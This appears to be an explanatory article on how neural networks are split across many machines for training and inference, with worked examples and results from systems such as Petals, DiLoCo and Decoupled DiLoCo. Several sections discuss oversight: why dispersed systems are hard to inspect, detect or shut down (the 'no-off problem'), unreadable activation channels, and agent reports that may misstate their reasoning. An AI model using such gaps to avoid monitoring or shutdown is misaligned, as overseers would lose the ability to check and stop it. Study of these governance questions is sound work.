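# AI systems spread across many machines or materials: how they compute, and how they can be monitored and shut down

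## What it means for an AI system to be spread over many parts

A dispersed AI system does its computation on many separate parts rather than on one machine. The parts may be processors in a single hall, computers on different continents that belong to different people, or elements of a material that do arithmetic by conducting current or bending under load. Each self-contained part is called a node. A few quantities that every neural network has determine what a node must store, what it must send, and what is lost if it fails.

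### How a network computes and learns

A neural network computes through many steps of simple arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes layers of small processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, with connections of varying strength between them. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by the strength of its connection and adds up the results. These strengths are the network's parameters, or weights. In a model that processes images, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to faces. These responses develop through training, which adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, and are not written in by programmers.

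After adding, a unit applies a nonlinear function to the result, for instance by replacing every negative number with zero. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of neural networks built from unusual materials, explains that without this step a network reduces to a single multiplication, however many layers it has.

Activations are the intermediate values that the units produce, and a forward pass is one run from input to output. The system computes new activations for every input, but only training changes the parameters.

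For example, a network might have three parameters, all of them weights. Its inputs are 1 and 2, and a single middle unit weights them by 0.5 and 0.25, which gives an activation of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. The bend does not change this number because it is positive. The output unit multiplies the activation by a weight of 3, giving an answer of 3. If the correct answer is 2, the error is 0.5 by the usual measure, which is half the squared difference.

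The next step in training is to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with each parameter. The backward pass computes it starting from the output. The error rises with the output at a rate of 3 − 2 = 1. The output is the weight times the activation, so the error changes at a rate of 1 × 1 = 1 with the output weight and 1 × 3 = 3 with the activation. Carrying that 3 back through the first layer gives 3 × 1 = 3 for the first weight and 3 × 2 = 6 for the second. The update then subtracts a small fraction of its gradient, say a hundredth, from each parameter, so 3 becomes 2.99, 0.5 becomes 0.47 and 0.25 becomes 0.19. On the same inputs, the network now outputs about 2.54 instead of 3, which is closer to the target of 2.

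The network can be split between its two layers. Machine A then stores the inputs and the first two weights, and machine B stores the output weight and the correct answer.

| Quantity | Value | Where it sits | Does it cross the cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1 and 2 | A | No |
| First-layer parameters | 0.5 and 0.25 | A | No |
| Activation | 1 | Computed on A, used on B | Yes, from A to B |
| Output parameter | 3 | B | No |
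| Correct answer | 2 | B | No |
| Gradient for the activation | 3 | Computed on B, used on A | Yes, from B to A |
| Gradients for the parameters | 3 and 6; 1 | With the parameter concerned | No |

A and B each send the other one number. B has to compute the 3 it sends back with its old weight, before updating it, and A has to keep its inputs in memory until the 3 arrives. The result is exactly what a single machine would have computed. *TL++* (Batbaatar and Yoon, 2026) describes this exchange, usually called split learning, in which a node with private data runs the first layers and a server runs the rest. *LightSplit* (2026) describes a variant in which the owner of the data keeps the last layers as well as the first, so the correct answers stay with the owner too. The traffic can still expose private data, and *TL++* cites attacks that reconstruct the inputs from the activations and gradients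 alone.

Traffic across such a cut depends on how many activations cross it, while the parameters, which are far more numerous, stay where they are. In a small image-recognition test, Batbaatar and Yoon's version sent about a thirteenth as much data per step as exchanging the full model would have. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* that Jacob Austin and colleagues published at Google DeepMind in 2025, uses the example of LLaMA-2 13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters and layers that pass on 5,120 numbers for each token (a word or fragment of one). At two bytes a number, one token sends about 10 kilobytes across a cut, while the parameters take up 26 gigabytes. But training processes many tokens before each update. With 3 million of them, a batch size the chapter uses in an exercise, the activations come to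 roughly 31 gigabytes, and the gradients sent back add the same amount. A cut between layers therefore requires sending very little data to answer one question, but may not reduce traffic at all during training.

### Why every large model is already in parts

Even at a single site, training a large model has to be spread over several chips because one chip doesn't have enough memory. Training requires storing the parameters, their gradients, the activations and some running averages that the update rule keeps for each parameter. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, puts the total at about 16 bytes per parameter, not counting activations. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 on an H100, a widely used AI processor. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill fourteen H100s even without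 the activations.

No frontier model trains on one device, so we learn very little about a system from knowing only that it runs on many chips. The open question is how loosely the parts can be connected: how slow the links can be, how rarely the parts can communicate, and how little reason their owners can have to trust each other.

### Pieces, copies and modules

Machines A and B each hold part of the model, and neither can produce an answer without the other. An additional machine can instead hold a complete copy of the model and train on different examples, which engineers call data parallelism. Suppose machine C holds all three of the original parameters and trains on an example with inputs 2 and 0 and a correct answer of 4. It answers 3, which is too low, and its gradients for the three parameters are −6, 0 and −1. The first example gave gradients of 3, 6 and 1. The machines that hold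 the two copies average the gradients to −1.5, 3 and 0 and make the same update, so the copies stay identical. The output weight does not change, because the two examples called for equal and opposite changes. Each copy sends one number per parameter, however many examples it has worked through.

B holds a piece of the network, so if it breaks down and nobody has a duplicate of its weight, the network is lost. C holds a copy, so if it breaks down, training continues with fewer examples per step and nothing is lost. Discussions of dispersed AI often confuse splitting a model into pieces with copying it. A model that no one holds in full may not survive the loss of a machine, and a model that would survive the loss of any machine may still be held in full by someone.

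Most real training runs both split the model across chips and copy it. In the usual arrangement in How To Scale Your Model, the model is divided among the chips within one tightly wired cluster, and each further cluster gets its own copy. In another common scheme, a chip stores only a fraction of each layer. It fetches the rest just before it needs it, computes with the full layer, and then discards what it fetched, so it holds the full layer only temporarily.

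A modular system is different, because each component works by itself. Suppose one company trains a speech recogniser, a second a language model and a third a voice synthesiser, and a developer connects them to make a telephone assistant. The recogniser sends the language model text that a person can read, and no gradient crossed the boundary between them in training. Whether gradients crossed the boundary is probably the best test of whether components are modules, because names mislead. Many current models contain "experts", parallel blocks among which the network routes its tokens, and *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* describes how engineers place each expert on a different machine. These experts are pieces of one network rather than modules, because they normally learn together and an expert alone can do nothing useful with a sentence.

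### Distance, ownership and size

A dispersed system raises three separate questions, and the most familiar is how far apart its parts are. Distance matters because it slows communication between the parts, even within one building. The Google processor that *How To Scale Your Model* uses as its main example can exchange about 180 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, counting both directions, but can send only about 6 gigabytes a second to chips outside its cluster. Home Internet connections are orders of magnitude slower still.

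The parts of a system may also have one owner or many. An owner can read what is on a machine, alter it or switch it off, so ownership determines who could carry out an instruction and who could refuse. The number of owners need not depend on how far apart the parts are, since one company may run a model across a continent and rival companies may rent space in the same hall. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites Folding@home as an example of volunteers pooling hardware on a very large scale. The project simulates proteins on donated computers and had some 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. The paper warns that AI training is a different kind of workload and that the raw total cannot be applied to it directly.

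Parts also differ in size, meaning how much each can hold and do. Kryś and colleagues note that a single Apple desktop machine with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, a model of 671 billion parameters, so one node can hold an entire copy. In physical neural networks, by contrast, the material itself carries out the computation. Fischer and colleagues describe how one weight may be the conductance of one component or the stiffness of one beam, and how currents adding up where wires meet produce the weighted sum. A part this simple has no spare memory for a log and no software to act on a command. Yet a whole network of such parts may sit on one laboratory bench and belong to one person, which is a reason to consider size separately from the other two questions.

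### Distributed and decentralised training

Policy writing tends to blur distance and ownership. "Distributed training" once meant any training on more than one processor, and Kryś and colleagues argue that the phrase has lost its use now that all frontier training fits the description. They propose to keep it for training across physically distant sites under one coordinating organisation. "Decentralised training" would then mean training on computers that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. Their grid crosses the number of parties with the number of sites:

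| | One site | Many sites |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised: Grok 3, from xAI | Distributed: GPT-4.5, from OpenAI |
| **Many parties** | Multi-party centralised: no known example | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1, from the startup Prime Intellect |

Companies train models across several sites mainly because of electricity. The largest training runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and few places can supply much more than that to one customer. Decentralised projects aim to build models that their contributors own in common and that can rival those of the big companies. Both rely on low-communication training, a technique that lets copies of a model train for long stretches without communicating.

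The distinction is useful, but the grid does not quite match the definitions. It sorts runs by how many parties contribute computers, while the definition of decentralised training depends on whether anyone coordinates them, and a run with many contributors can still have a clear organiser. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a centre can persist. All copies may synchronise through a single server, or an organisation may assign the work and monitor the machines. They report that no training protocol had eliminated every such centre by mid-2025. INTELLECT-1 is therefore better evidence that contributors on different continents can train a model together than that they can do so with no one in charge. The difference matters greatly for oversight, because a regulator can contact an organiser.

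Overseeing any AI system involves four tasks, and spreading the system over many parts affects each one differently. To read what the system is computing, an overseer has to recover parameters and activations that lie on many nodes and keep changing during the inspection. The overseer also has to check that each node did the work it reported. Those reports are hard to trust in the networks that *Beyond Training* (2026) describes, where a single request passes through machines that nobody has vetted. Detecting such a system from outside is difficult because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, most monitoring proposals assume that frontier training happens in large data centres that an observer can identify. Stopping the system may require removing one irreplaceable part or every copy, and where many parties train and run a model together, no single party may be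 able to stop it. The researcher Alexander Long calls this the no-off problem.

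## Running one model across many machines

Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, sends less data between machines than training does. The parameters no longer change, so the machines exchange activations but not gradients. But a language model writes one token at a time, running a complete forward pass to choose each token and adding it to the text before choosing the next. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, point out that this multiplies the exchanges between machines. In training, the 500 tokens of a passage go through the machines together, whereas writing the same passage takes 500 passes through every machine.

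### Where to cut

Projects that spread a model over the Internet usually split it between layers, which engineers call pipeline parallelism. Each machine holds consecutive layers, say layers 1 to 8, and passes the activations from layer 8 to the machine that holds layers 9 to 16. The last machine picks the next token and sends it back to the first, so the machines form a ring. Each machine also stores some of what its layers computed for earlier tokens, called the KV cache, because processing later tokens requires those values. With the cache, only the newest token's activations have to travel between machines, but if a machine disappears, its part of the cache is lost.

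Tensor parallelism splits the layers themselves instead, so that every machine holds a slice of every layer. In the three-parameter network from earlier, one machine would compute 0.5 × 1 and another 0.25 × 2. Each would get 0.5, and neither would have the activation of 1 until they added their results. They have to add them before applying the nonlinear function, because it must act on the sum. If the two results were 3 and −2, the function would leave their sum of 1 unchanged, but applying it to each result separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Each layer of a language model contains two blocks, one that draws on earlier tokens (attention) and one that works on each token alone (feed-forward). The machines have to add their results after each block, so twice per layer.

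When a model's experts sit on different machines, the machine handling a token sends the token's activations to the few experts the network selects and waits for their outputs. Mesh LLM, an open-source program for pooling computers, is advertised as dividing experts among machines with no traffic between them while a model runs. That is possible only if each machine answers using just the experts it has, so the answers come from only part of the model and may be worse.

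| Cut | What each machine holds | What it sends | How often, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between layers | A run of whole layers | The token's activations, to the next machine | Once |
| Within layers | A slice of every layer | Its partial results, to all the other machines | Twice per layer |
| Between experts | Some of the experts in each layer | Activations out, expert outputs back | Up to one round trip per layer with experts |

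Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, proposes models whose pieces no participant could ever collect into a whole.

### The cost of waiting

For example, a model with 80 layers might be split across ten machines, with eight layers on each. If each layer passes on 8,192 values per token, at 16 bits (two bytes) per value, each machine sends the next one about 16 kilobytes per token. If a signal takes 50 milliseconds to get from any machine to any other, the nine hops down the chain and one hop back to the start add 500 milliseconds of waiting per token, so the user gets at most two tokens a second.

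If the same ten machines split each layer between them, they have to combine results twice in each of the 80 layers, or 160 times per token. At 50 milliseconds each time, that takes 8 seconds per token. A 300-token answer would take 40 minutes this way, compared with two and a half minutes on the chain. Dividing the model by experts can be just as slow if every layer has experts and the chosen ones are always on another machine.

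Even the 8 seconds per token assumes that each of the ten machines can send to all the others at once. SwarmLLM, an open-source program for running models on a peer-to-peer network, passes partial results around a ring when four or more machines share a layer. A standard ring of ten needs 18 steps for one exchange, which would raise the time per token to 144 seconds. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) states that the number of exchanges grows with the number of machines when the model is split between layers, and with the number of machines times the number of layers when it is split within them. SwarmLLM therefore splits layers only among machines whose round-trip delay is 10 milliseconds or less.

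Bandwidth hardly matters to this user. At 100 megabits per second, 16 kilobytes take 1.3 milliseconds to send, so infinite bandwidth would only reduce the time per token from 512 milliseconds to 500. Sending would take longer than the delay only if the link were slower than about 2.6 megabits per second. Computing takes more time than sending. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives a time of 1 to 3 milliseconds per layer on a desktop graphics card, which comes to between 80 and 240 milliseconds for 80 layers.

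Bandwidth matters while the model processes the prompt, because the data for all the prompt's tokens is sent together. A 2,000-token prompt puts 33 megabytes on each link, which takes 2.6 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. Limited bandwidth slows larger models relatively less. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites a "square-cube law", by which doubling a model's width doubles the data it sends but quadruples the computation. The latency of each hop stays the same.

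### Serving many users at once

While one user's token is in transit, most machines in the chain are idle, and serving other users fills some of that time. Prime Intellect explains that serving more users adds little computing time because a graphics processor generating text spends most of each step fetching parameters from its own memory. Once it has them, it can apply them to two texts in about the time it needs for one.

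With 32 users, each hop in the ten-machine chain carries 32 × 16 kilobytes, which takes 42 milliseconds to send at 100 megabits per second. One round then takes about 0.88 seconds, not counting computing time, and yields 32 tokens. Batching the users together this way raises the chain's total output from about two tokens a second to 36, but each user gets only about 1.1 tokens a second, compared with nearly two for a lone user.

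Memory limits how many users' texts can be processed at once, because each text needs its own cache. For Llama-2 13B, Prime Intellect calculates that the cache takes 0.82 megabytes per token, or 3.35 gigabytes for a text of 4,096 tokens, so an 80-gigabyte processor has room for only 15 such texts beside the parameters. Adding machines to the chain adds memory but also adds hops. Prime Intellect estimates that a longer chain raises total output only when a step of computing takes longer than a hop. Steps often take less than 20 milliseconds, while a hop between continents commonly takes 100, so short chains usually produce more output.

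Chen and colleagues measured the effect with a 30-billion-parameter model on three machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. They ran 32 requests at a time, which put 416 kilobytes on each link. Each transfer took 57.9 milliseconds, compared with 10.1 in a data centre, and communication's share of running time rose from 18% to 57%. To reduce these delays, their system, BloomBee, moves caches into the computer's ordinary memory, so that fewer graphics cards can hold the model and the chain has fewer hops. It also compresses the activations by about a quarter without losing information, and splits the batch into groups so that it can send one group's activations while processing another's. On a network held to 20 megabits per second, BloomBee produced 1.76 times as many tokens as Petals, the earlier system that Borzunov and colleagues built. Its total was 67 tokens a second, or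 about two for each of the 32 requests.

Another way to reduce waiting is to get more than one token from each pass through the machines. In speculative decoding, a small model on the user's machine drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Suppose the small model drafts eight tokens and the large model accepts three. For one user on the ten-machine chain, the drafts lengthen the message and slow the pass to about 594 milliseconds, but the user gets five tokens a second instead of two. With 32 users, the drafts congest the links. A pass then takes 3.5 seconds, so each user waits 1.2 seconds per token, compared with 0.88 seconds without drafting.

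Chen and colleagues' formula includes the same trade-off, and BloomBee switched drafting off in their tests at 500 megabits per second and below. Those tests varied bandwidth rather than delay, so they probably understate how much drafting can save a single user whose model is spread over a long distance.

### Petals and its successors

Petals, first released in 2022, let volunteers each host some of a model's layers on their own graphics cards. Borzunov and colleagues first tested it on a simulated network, running Llama 2 70B (70 billion parameters) on three servers. With a round-trip delay under 5 milliseconds, the system generated 2.29 tokens a second, whether the links carried 1 gigabit or 100 megabits per second. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the rate fell to 1.57.

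These rates correspond to 437 and 637 milliseconds per token. The extra 200 milliseconds equals four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds each, from the user's machine through the three servers and back. The same calculation underestimates the added time for longer chains. When BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, ran on twelve virtual servers, the same change in delay added about 950 milliseconds, but thirteen trips would account for only 650.

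Borzunov and colleagues also ran BLOOM on 14 real servers in Europe and North America, which produced 0.83 tokens a second. This is slow, but faster than using one graphics card and loading the layers one after another from the computer's ordinary memory, which could have produced at most 0.18 tokens a second.

Volunteers' machines also drop out, but the chain can keep running if another machine has a copy of the missing layers. In Petals, the user's machine saves the inputs to each stage of the chain, so a replacement server with the same layers can rebuild the lost cache. Borzunov and colleagues tested this by generating 1,024 tokens with a smaller model on a four-stage chain. When one transfer in a thousand failed, Petals generated 7.76 tokens a second, compared with 0.48 for a system that started again after each failure. When one in a hundred failed, Petals still generated 2.17 tokens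 a second, and the other system had not finished after an hour.

Later systems choose their machines more carefully. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses as few stages as possible and keeps each copy of the model within one region. Its reported output is up to 3.6 times that of earlier decentralised systems, and 1.58 times on average. Every machine publishes its speed and network delays every second or two. Using these figures, the scheduler looks for the quickest route through all the layers for each request, and may combine layers from different copies of the model. Two requests from the same person may therefore run on different machines, so a list of the machines that handled one request may be out of date by the next.

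The largest volunteer effort among these is described in Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025). Contributors supplied 1,253 graphics processors, which helped to generate four million worked solutions to reasoning problems in three days. Some of the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, whose layers the organisers divided among chains of machines. The chains could be very short, and one published configuration links just two machines with eight processors each. The project is good evidence that volunteers can supply a large volume of output, but little evidence of how quickly they could answer a person, because nobody was waiting for a reply.

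The 2026 systems that run fastest for a single user keep their machines close together. *Prima.cpp* (Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a 70-billion-parameter model on four household devices at 674 milliseconds per token, about 1.5 tokens a second. A 32-billion-parameter model with speculative decoding reached 26 tokens a second. Wider networks have become easier to join. A new installation of SwarmLLM joins the public network automatically, and in September 2026 its developers reported that three machines on two continents had served a 14-billion-parameter model too large for any one of them to hold. That month, *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised* (Belshaw and Watson, 2026) invited people with no engineering background to an hour-long online session to run one model together on their own computers.

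### The limits set by signal speed

Better equipment can reduce the delay between machines, but the speed of light sets a minimum. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. The table applies that speed to the 80-layer model, assuming that every hop spans the full distance and computing takes no time.

| Length of each hop | Signal delay, one way | One token, ten-machine chain | One token, cut within layers |
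|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres (a room) | 0.00005 ms | 0.0005 ms | 0.008 ms |
| 50 kilometres (a city) | 0.25 ms | 2.5 ms | 40 ms |
| 4,000 kilometres (a continent) | 20 ms | 0.2 s | 3.2 s |
| 20,000 kilometres (halfway round the Earth) | 100 ms | 1 s | 16 s |

Over long distances, real networks come close to these figures. *KVCompass* (2026) simulates computers in 16 regions from South Africa to Japan, with one-way delays of 9 to 144 milliseconds, partly estimated from distance. Over ordinary fibre, a chain with ten hops of 20,000 kilometres cannot complete more than one pass a second for one user. Radio or laser links, whose signals travel about 300,000 kilometres a second through air or space, could shorten the pass to about 0.67 seconds over the same distance. Faster processors could not reduce this travel time, but shorter routes or fewer machines could, and generating more tokens per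 pass could speed up the output without reducing it.

*The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) studied the general problem long before anyone ran language models this way. It compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time the system takes for one processing step. The ratio of crossing time to step time is about 1 in the human brain, where a signal takes roughly a millisecond to travel ten centimetres and a neural cycle takes about as long. In the microprocessors of 1999, the ratio was a hundredth or less.

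The same ratio is far lower for a model cut between layers than for one cut within them. On the ten-machine chain, each machine computes for 8 to 24 milliseconds (eight layers at 1 to 3 milliseconds each) and the hop takes 50, so the ratio is between 2 and 6. Relative to its speed, a model cut this way and spread over a continent is only a little worse connected than a brain. When the machines divide each layer, they compute for about a tenth of a millisecond between exchanges, so the ratio is roughly 300 to 1,000 and they would spend nearly all their time waiting.

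Sandberg reasons that the human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so a similar mind running at human speed, with signals travelling at the speed of light, could be as much as 30,000 kilometres across, wider than the Earth, before delays slowed it down. Faster systems have to be smaller. Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a system taking a step every nanosecond can stay synchronised only over a few centimetres, while one the size of a planet can take about 25 steps a second.

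These limits apply to parts that must stay synchronized. Sandberg proposes avoiding them with a hierarchy, in which small groups work quickly by themselves and a slower level coordinates them. The proposal is modelled on the human brain, where low-level systems handle most perception and behaviour and slower, higher levels step in when needed. Sandberg conjectures that much larger minds could work the same way, with more levels.

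### Teams of whole models

Whole copies of a model that send each other text form a hierarchy of this kind. Each copy runs at full speed on its own machine, or a few close together, and contacts the others only when it has something to send. Agents are models that pursue a task over many steps and can use tools. In a team of agents, one might divide up a problem, send out the parts and combine the reports.

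Distance slows such a team very little. An agent that writes 30 tokens a second takes 23 seconds to write a 700-token report. The report is a few kilobytes of text, so sending it to another continent adds perhaps a tenth of a second. If the ten-machine chain wrote the same report, transit between machines would add 350 seconds.

Mesh LLM already has a simple form of this arrangement. A text-only model can query one that handles images, and a model whose answer is uncertain can get a second answer from a model with a different design. SwarmLLM gives agents tools for delegating a task and comparing replies from several models. A team is one system because its members' work depends on what the others send. The groups of machines in SYNTHETIC-2 ran many copies of the same models but solved separate problems, so they were not a team in this sense.

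A person with access to the machines can read the tasks, questions, intermediate findings and final reports that the models in a team send each other. These messages record in words how the work was divided and what each model contributed. They do not show what each model computed before writing them, and a report may omit or misstate the reasons for its conclusion.

A chain that exchanges activations leaves no readable record between its two ends. Text enters at the first machine and comes out at the last, and each machine passes 8,192 numbers per token to the next. SwarmLLM presents this as a privacy feature, since the machines in the middle never receive the output as plain text. In an optional layout, the user's own machine holds both the first and the last layers, so no other machine receives any text. This adds about one more round trip per token.

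But a program can still extract information from numbers that mean nothing to a person. BloomBee includes a small trained component that looks at the activations leaving the first machine and estimates which drafted tokens the full model will accept. Chen and colleagues built it to save bandwidth, but it also shows that someone who has trained the right tool for a model can recover some of what that model is about to write partway through the chain. Both an overseer and a volunteer who wanted to spy on users could use such a tool.

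Complete copies of a model can also exchange data that people can't read. If two users' prompts begin with the same long text, one copy can fetch the other's KV cache for that text instead of computing it. KVCompass, a design for finding such caches across the Internet, was simulated with 128 machines, each holding a complete model of 8 billion parameters. SwarmLLM reports that the first token of a reply arrived 12.9 times sooner when the cache came from another machine. An overseer therefore can't assume that copies communicate in words just because each one could work alone.

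*Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes one channel for requests to other machines and a separate one for the activations of models divided by layers. Both are encrypted on the network, so reading them would require access to one of the machines. Logs kept there would contain questions and answers from the first channel but only arrays of numbers from the second.

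## Training one model across distant machines

Ordinary data-parallel training, in which the copies of a model average their gradients after every batch, is far too slow over home Internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, sending one set of gradients and receiving the average would take about eight days, at 32 bits per number and a typical upload speed of about 60 megabits a second. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million. That requires 235,000 updates, so the transfers alone would take about 5,000 years.

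The problem is how much data each machine sends and how often, and researchers have found ways to reduce both. Signal delay, which slows a chain of machines generating text, hardly matters in training because a tenth of a second is negligible compared with eight days.

### Synchronising less often

Most later projects build on DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). Each copy of the model trains alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges with the other copies.

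DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, works in rounds. A learner is a machine or cluster that holds one copy of the model, and all learners start a round with the same parameters. Each one trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, usually 500, and then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The learners average these differences, use the average to update the shared parameters, and start the next round from the result. If θ stands for the shared parameters and θ₁ to θₖ for those that the k learners end up with, the average difference is

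Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)] / k

Engineers call each difference a pseudo-gradient, because the update treats it as if it were a gradient.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, which starts at 1.0, and two learners finish their 500 steps at 0.8 and 0.6. The differences are 0.2 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.3, and subtracting that from 1.0 gives a new shared value of 0.7. This is just the average of 0.8 and 0.6. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly, so DiLoCo adds Nesterov momentum, a rule that keeps a decaying total m of past differences and pushes the parameters further in the direction they have been moving:

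m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

With β = 0.9, α = 0.7 and no earlier rounds, m becomes 0.3. The parameter moves by 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.27), or about 0.4, and ends at 0.6 instead of 0.7.

Unlike the earlier split between machines A and B, this procedure doesn't reproduce what a single machine would have computed. By its 500th step, a learner has taken 499 steps without any information from the others' data, and nothing guarantees that the average of several copies that have diverged will be a good model. The evidence for DiLoCo is therefore experimental. Its main test used eight learners and a language model with 150 million parameters, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data-parallel training with the same data and computation, and communicated 500 times less. Making all the updates one after another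 gave a better result, 14.72, but took eight times as long.

Synchronising the learners every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Giving each learner a different kind of text made little difference by the end of training. Adding more learners helped less and less. With 64 learners, perplexity was 14.96, barely better than with eight, although the larger group did eight times as much computation. None of these models had more than 400 million parameters.

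### Sending less at a time

Synchronising every 500 steps would cut Epoch AI's 5,000 years to about ten, which is still too long, so the messages must also be smaller. Quantisation rounds each number to a few bits, and sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both discard information, so small changes can fail to reach the other learners.

Error feedback solves this by saving whatever a learner did not send. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combine it with DiLoCo's long rounds in a method called SparseLoCo. Each learner keeps a store e, with one number per parameter. At the end of a round it adds its new differences to the store, sends the largest entries in rounded form, and subtracts what it sent:

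e ← βe + (θ − θᵢ)

message = largest entries of e, rounded

e ← e − message

Suppose a learner has two parameters but may send only one number per round. In the first round its differences are 0.30 and 0.20, so it sends 0.30 and keeps 0.20. In the second round they are 0.10 and 0.20. With β at 0.95, the value Sarfi and colleagues use, the stored 0.20 shrinks to 0.19, and adding the new 0.20 makes 0.39. This is larger than the first parameter's 0.10, so the learner sends it, and almost all of the second parameter's first-round change arrives one round late.

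The store also acts as momentum, because it builds up changes that keep pointing the same way. SparseLoCo therefore drops DiLoCo's separate momentum, and Sarfi and colleagues found that keeping both made the model much worse. In their main comparison, eight learners trained a model with 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Loss is another measure of prediction error. The last column is the size of a message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

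| Method | Final loss | One message | Exchanges | Total per learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB |
| DiLoCo, every 15 steps | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.12% of entries | 2.70 | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.78% of entries | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

At 3.12%, SparseLoCo almost matched ordinary training while sending roughly 900 times less data. The table doesn't show that each learner's downloads grow with the size of the group, unless a server combines the messages first. This happens because each learner picks different entries and downloads the messages of all the others. When messages are full-length, learners can add them up as they pass them along, so each learner handles about the same amount of data however many take part.

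### Training without waiting

Large companies also have reasons to want looser connections between machines. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the biggest clusters are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites in different regions. Hardware failures are another reason. If each chip breaks down once a year on average, a run on 1.2 million chips loses one every 26 seconds. In ordinary training, every chip must finish a step before any can begin the next, so a single failure can stop the whole run.

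DiLoCo has the same weakness, because no learner can start a round until the slowest has finished the previous one. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divided the parameters into fragments and synchronised them at different times while training continued. This lowers the peak demand on the links, but the learners must still progress at the same rate.

Google DeepMind published Decoupled DiLoCo in April 2026. It lets the learners, which each train a copy of the model, run at their own speeds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) adds a central synchroniser that holds the shared parameters and updates them in fragments. When a fragment is due for an update, the synchroniser waits only until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. It then merges those learners' changes to the fragment and sends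 back a new version, which each learner swaps in while it goes on training. The merge leaves out any learner that has broken down. Once repaired, that learner copies up-to-date parameters from another one and rejoins.

Because the learners work at different speeds, the synchroniser gives more weight to those that have processed more text. In the one-parameter example, suppose the learner that ended at 0.6 had processed half as many tokens as the other, in batches of the same size. Its difference of 0.4 would get half the weight of the other's 0.2, and the mean difference would be (2 × 0.2 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.27 instead of 0.3.

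Most of the tests used a quorum of one. On a mixture of faster and slower chips, the synchroniser then often merged a single learner at a time, so the model's average score on image tests fell to 25.7, from 37.6 when the synchroniser waited for all eight learners. Adding a short grace period brought the score back up to 37.0, with no time lost to waiting. During this period, the synchroniser waits for slower learners after reaching the quorum, provided the new fragment can still get back to the learners within two training steps.

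Douillard, Rush and colleagues compare their design, Decoupled DiLoCo, with the CAP theorem, which says that a database spread over several machines can't guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. When a network failure cuts some of the machines off, the database must either refuse some requests or risk giving out-of-date answers. In their version for training, consistency means that every chip has the same parameters, availability means that training continues when hardware fails, and partition tolerance means that it continues when the links are slow or broken. Ordinary training keeps consistency and gives up the other two, while Decoupled DiLoCo gives up consistency to keep the others.

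The comparison is only an analogy, and using out-of-date values does much less harm in training than in a database. A gradient computed from slightly old parameters usually still points in roughly the right direction, whereas an out-of-date bank balance is wrong. Tolerating old parameters does mean that the copies of the model differ from one another for most of the run.

The table gives results from a simulation in which each chip fails once a year on average. The first figure in each cell is goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training. The second is uptime, the share of time when at least part of the system is training.

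| Design | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stopping at each failure | 72% / 72% | 27% / 27% | 18% / 18% |
| Ordinary training that can continue on fewer chips | 88% / 88% | 58% / 59% | 40% / 42% |
| Decoupled, 2 learners | 94% / 100% | 70% / 90% | 54% / 80% |
| Decoupled, 8 learners | 98% / 100% | 88% / 100% | 80% / 99% |
| Decoupled, 16 learners | 99% / 100% | 93% / 100% | 86% / 99% |

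The company's announcement, Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), compares the 88% for eight learners with 27%. The fairer comparison is with 58%, because a well-run conventional system would drop the failed chips and continue training. The advantage is still large, and it came with little loss of quality. With failures simulated at the rate for 1.2 million chips, a model of 5 billion parameters scored 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for ordinary training.

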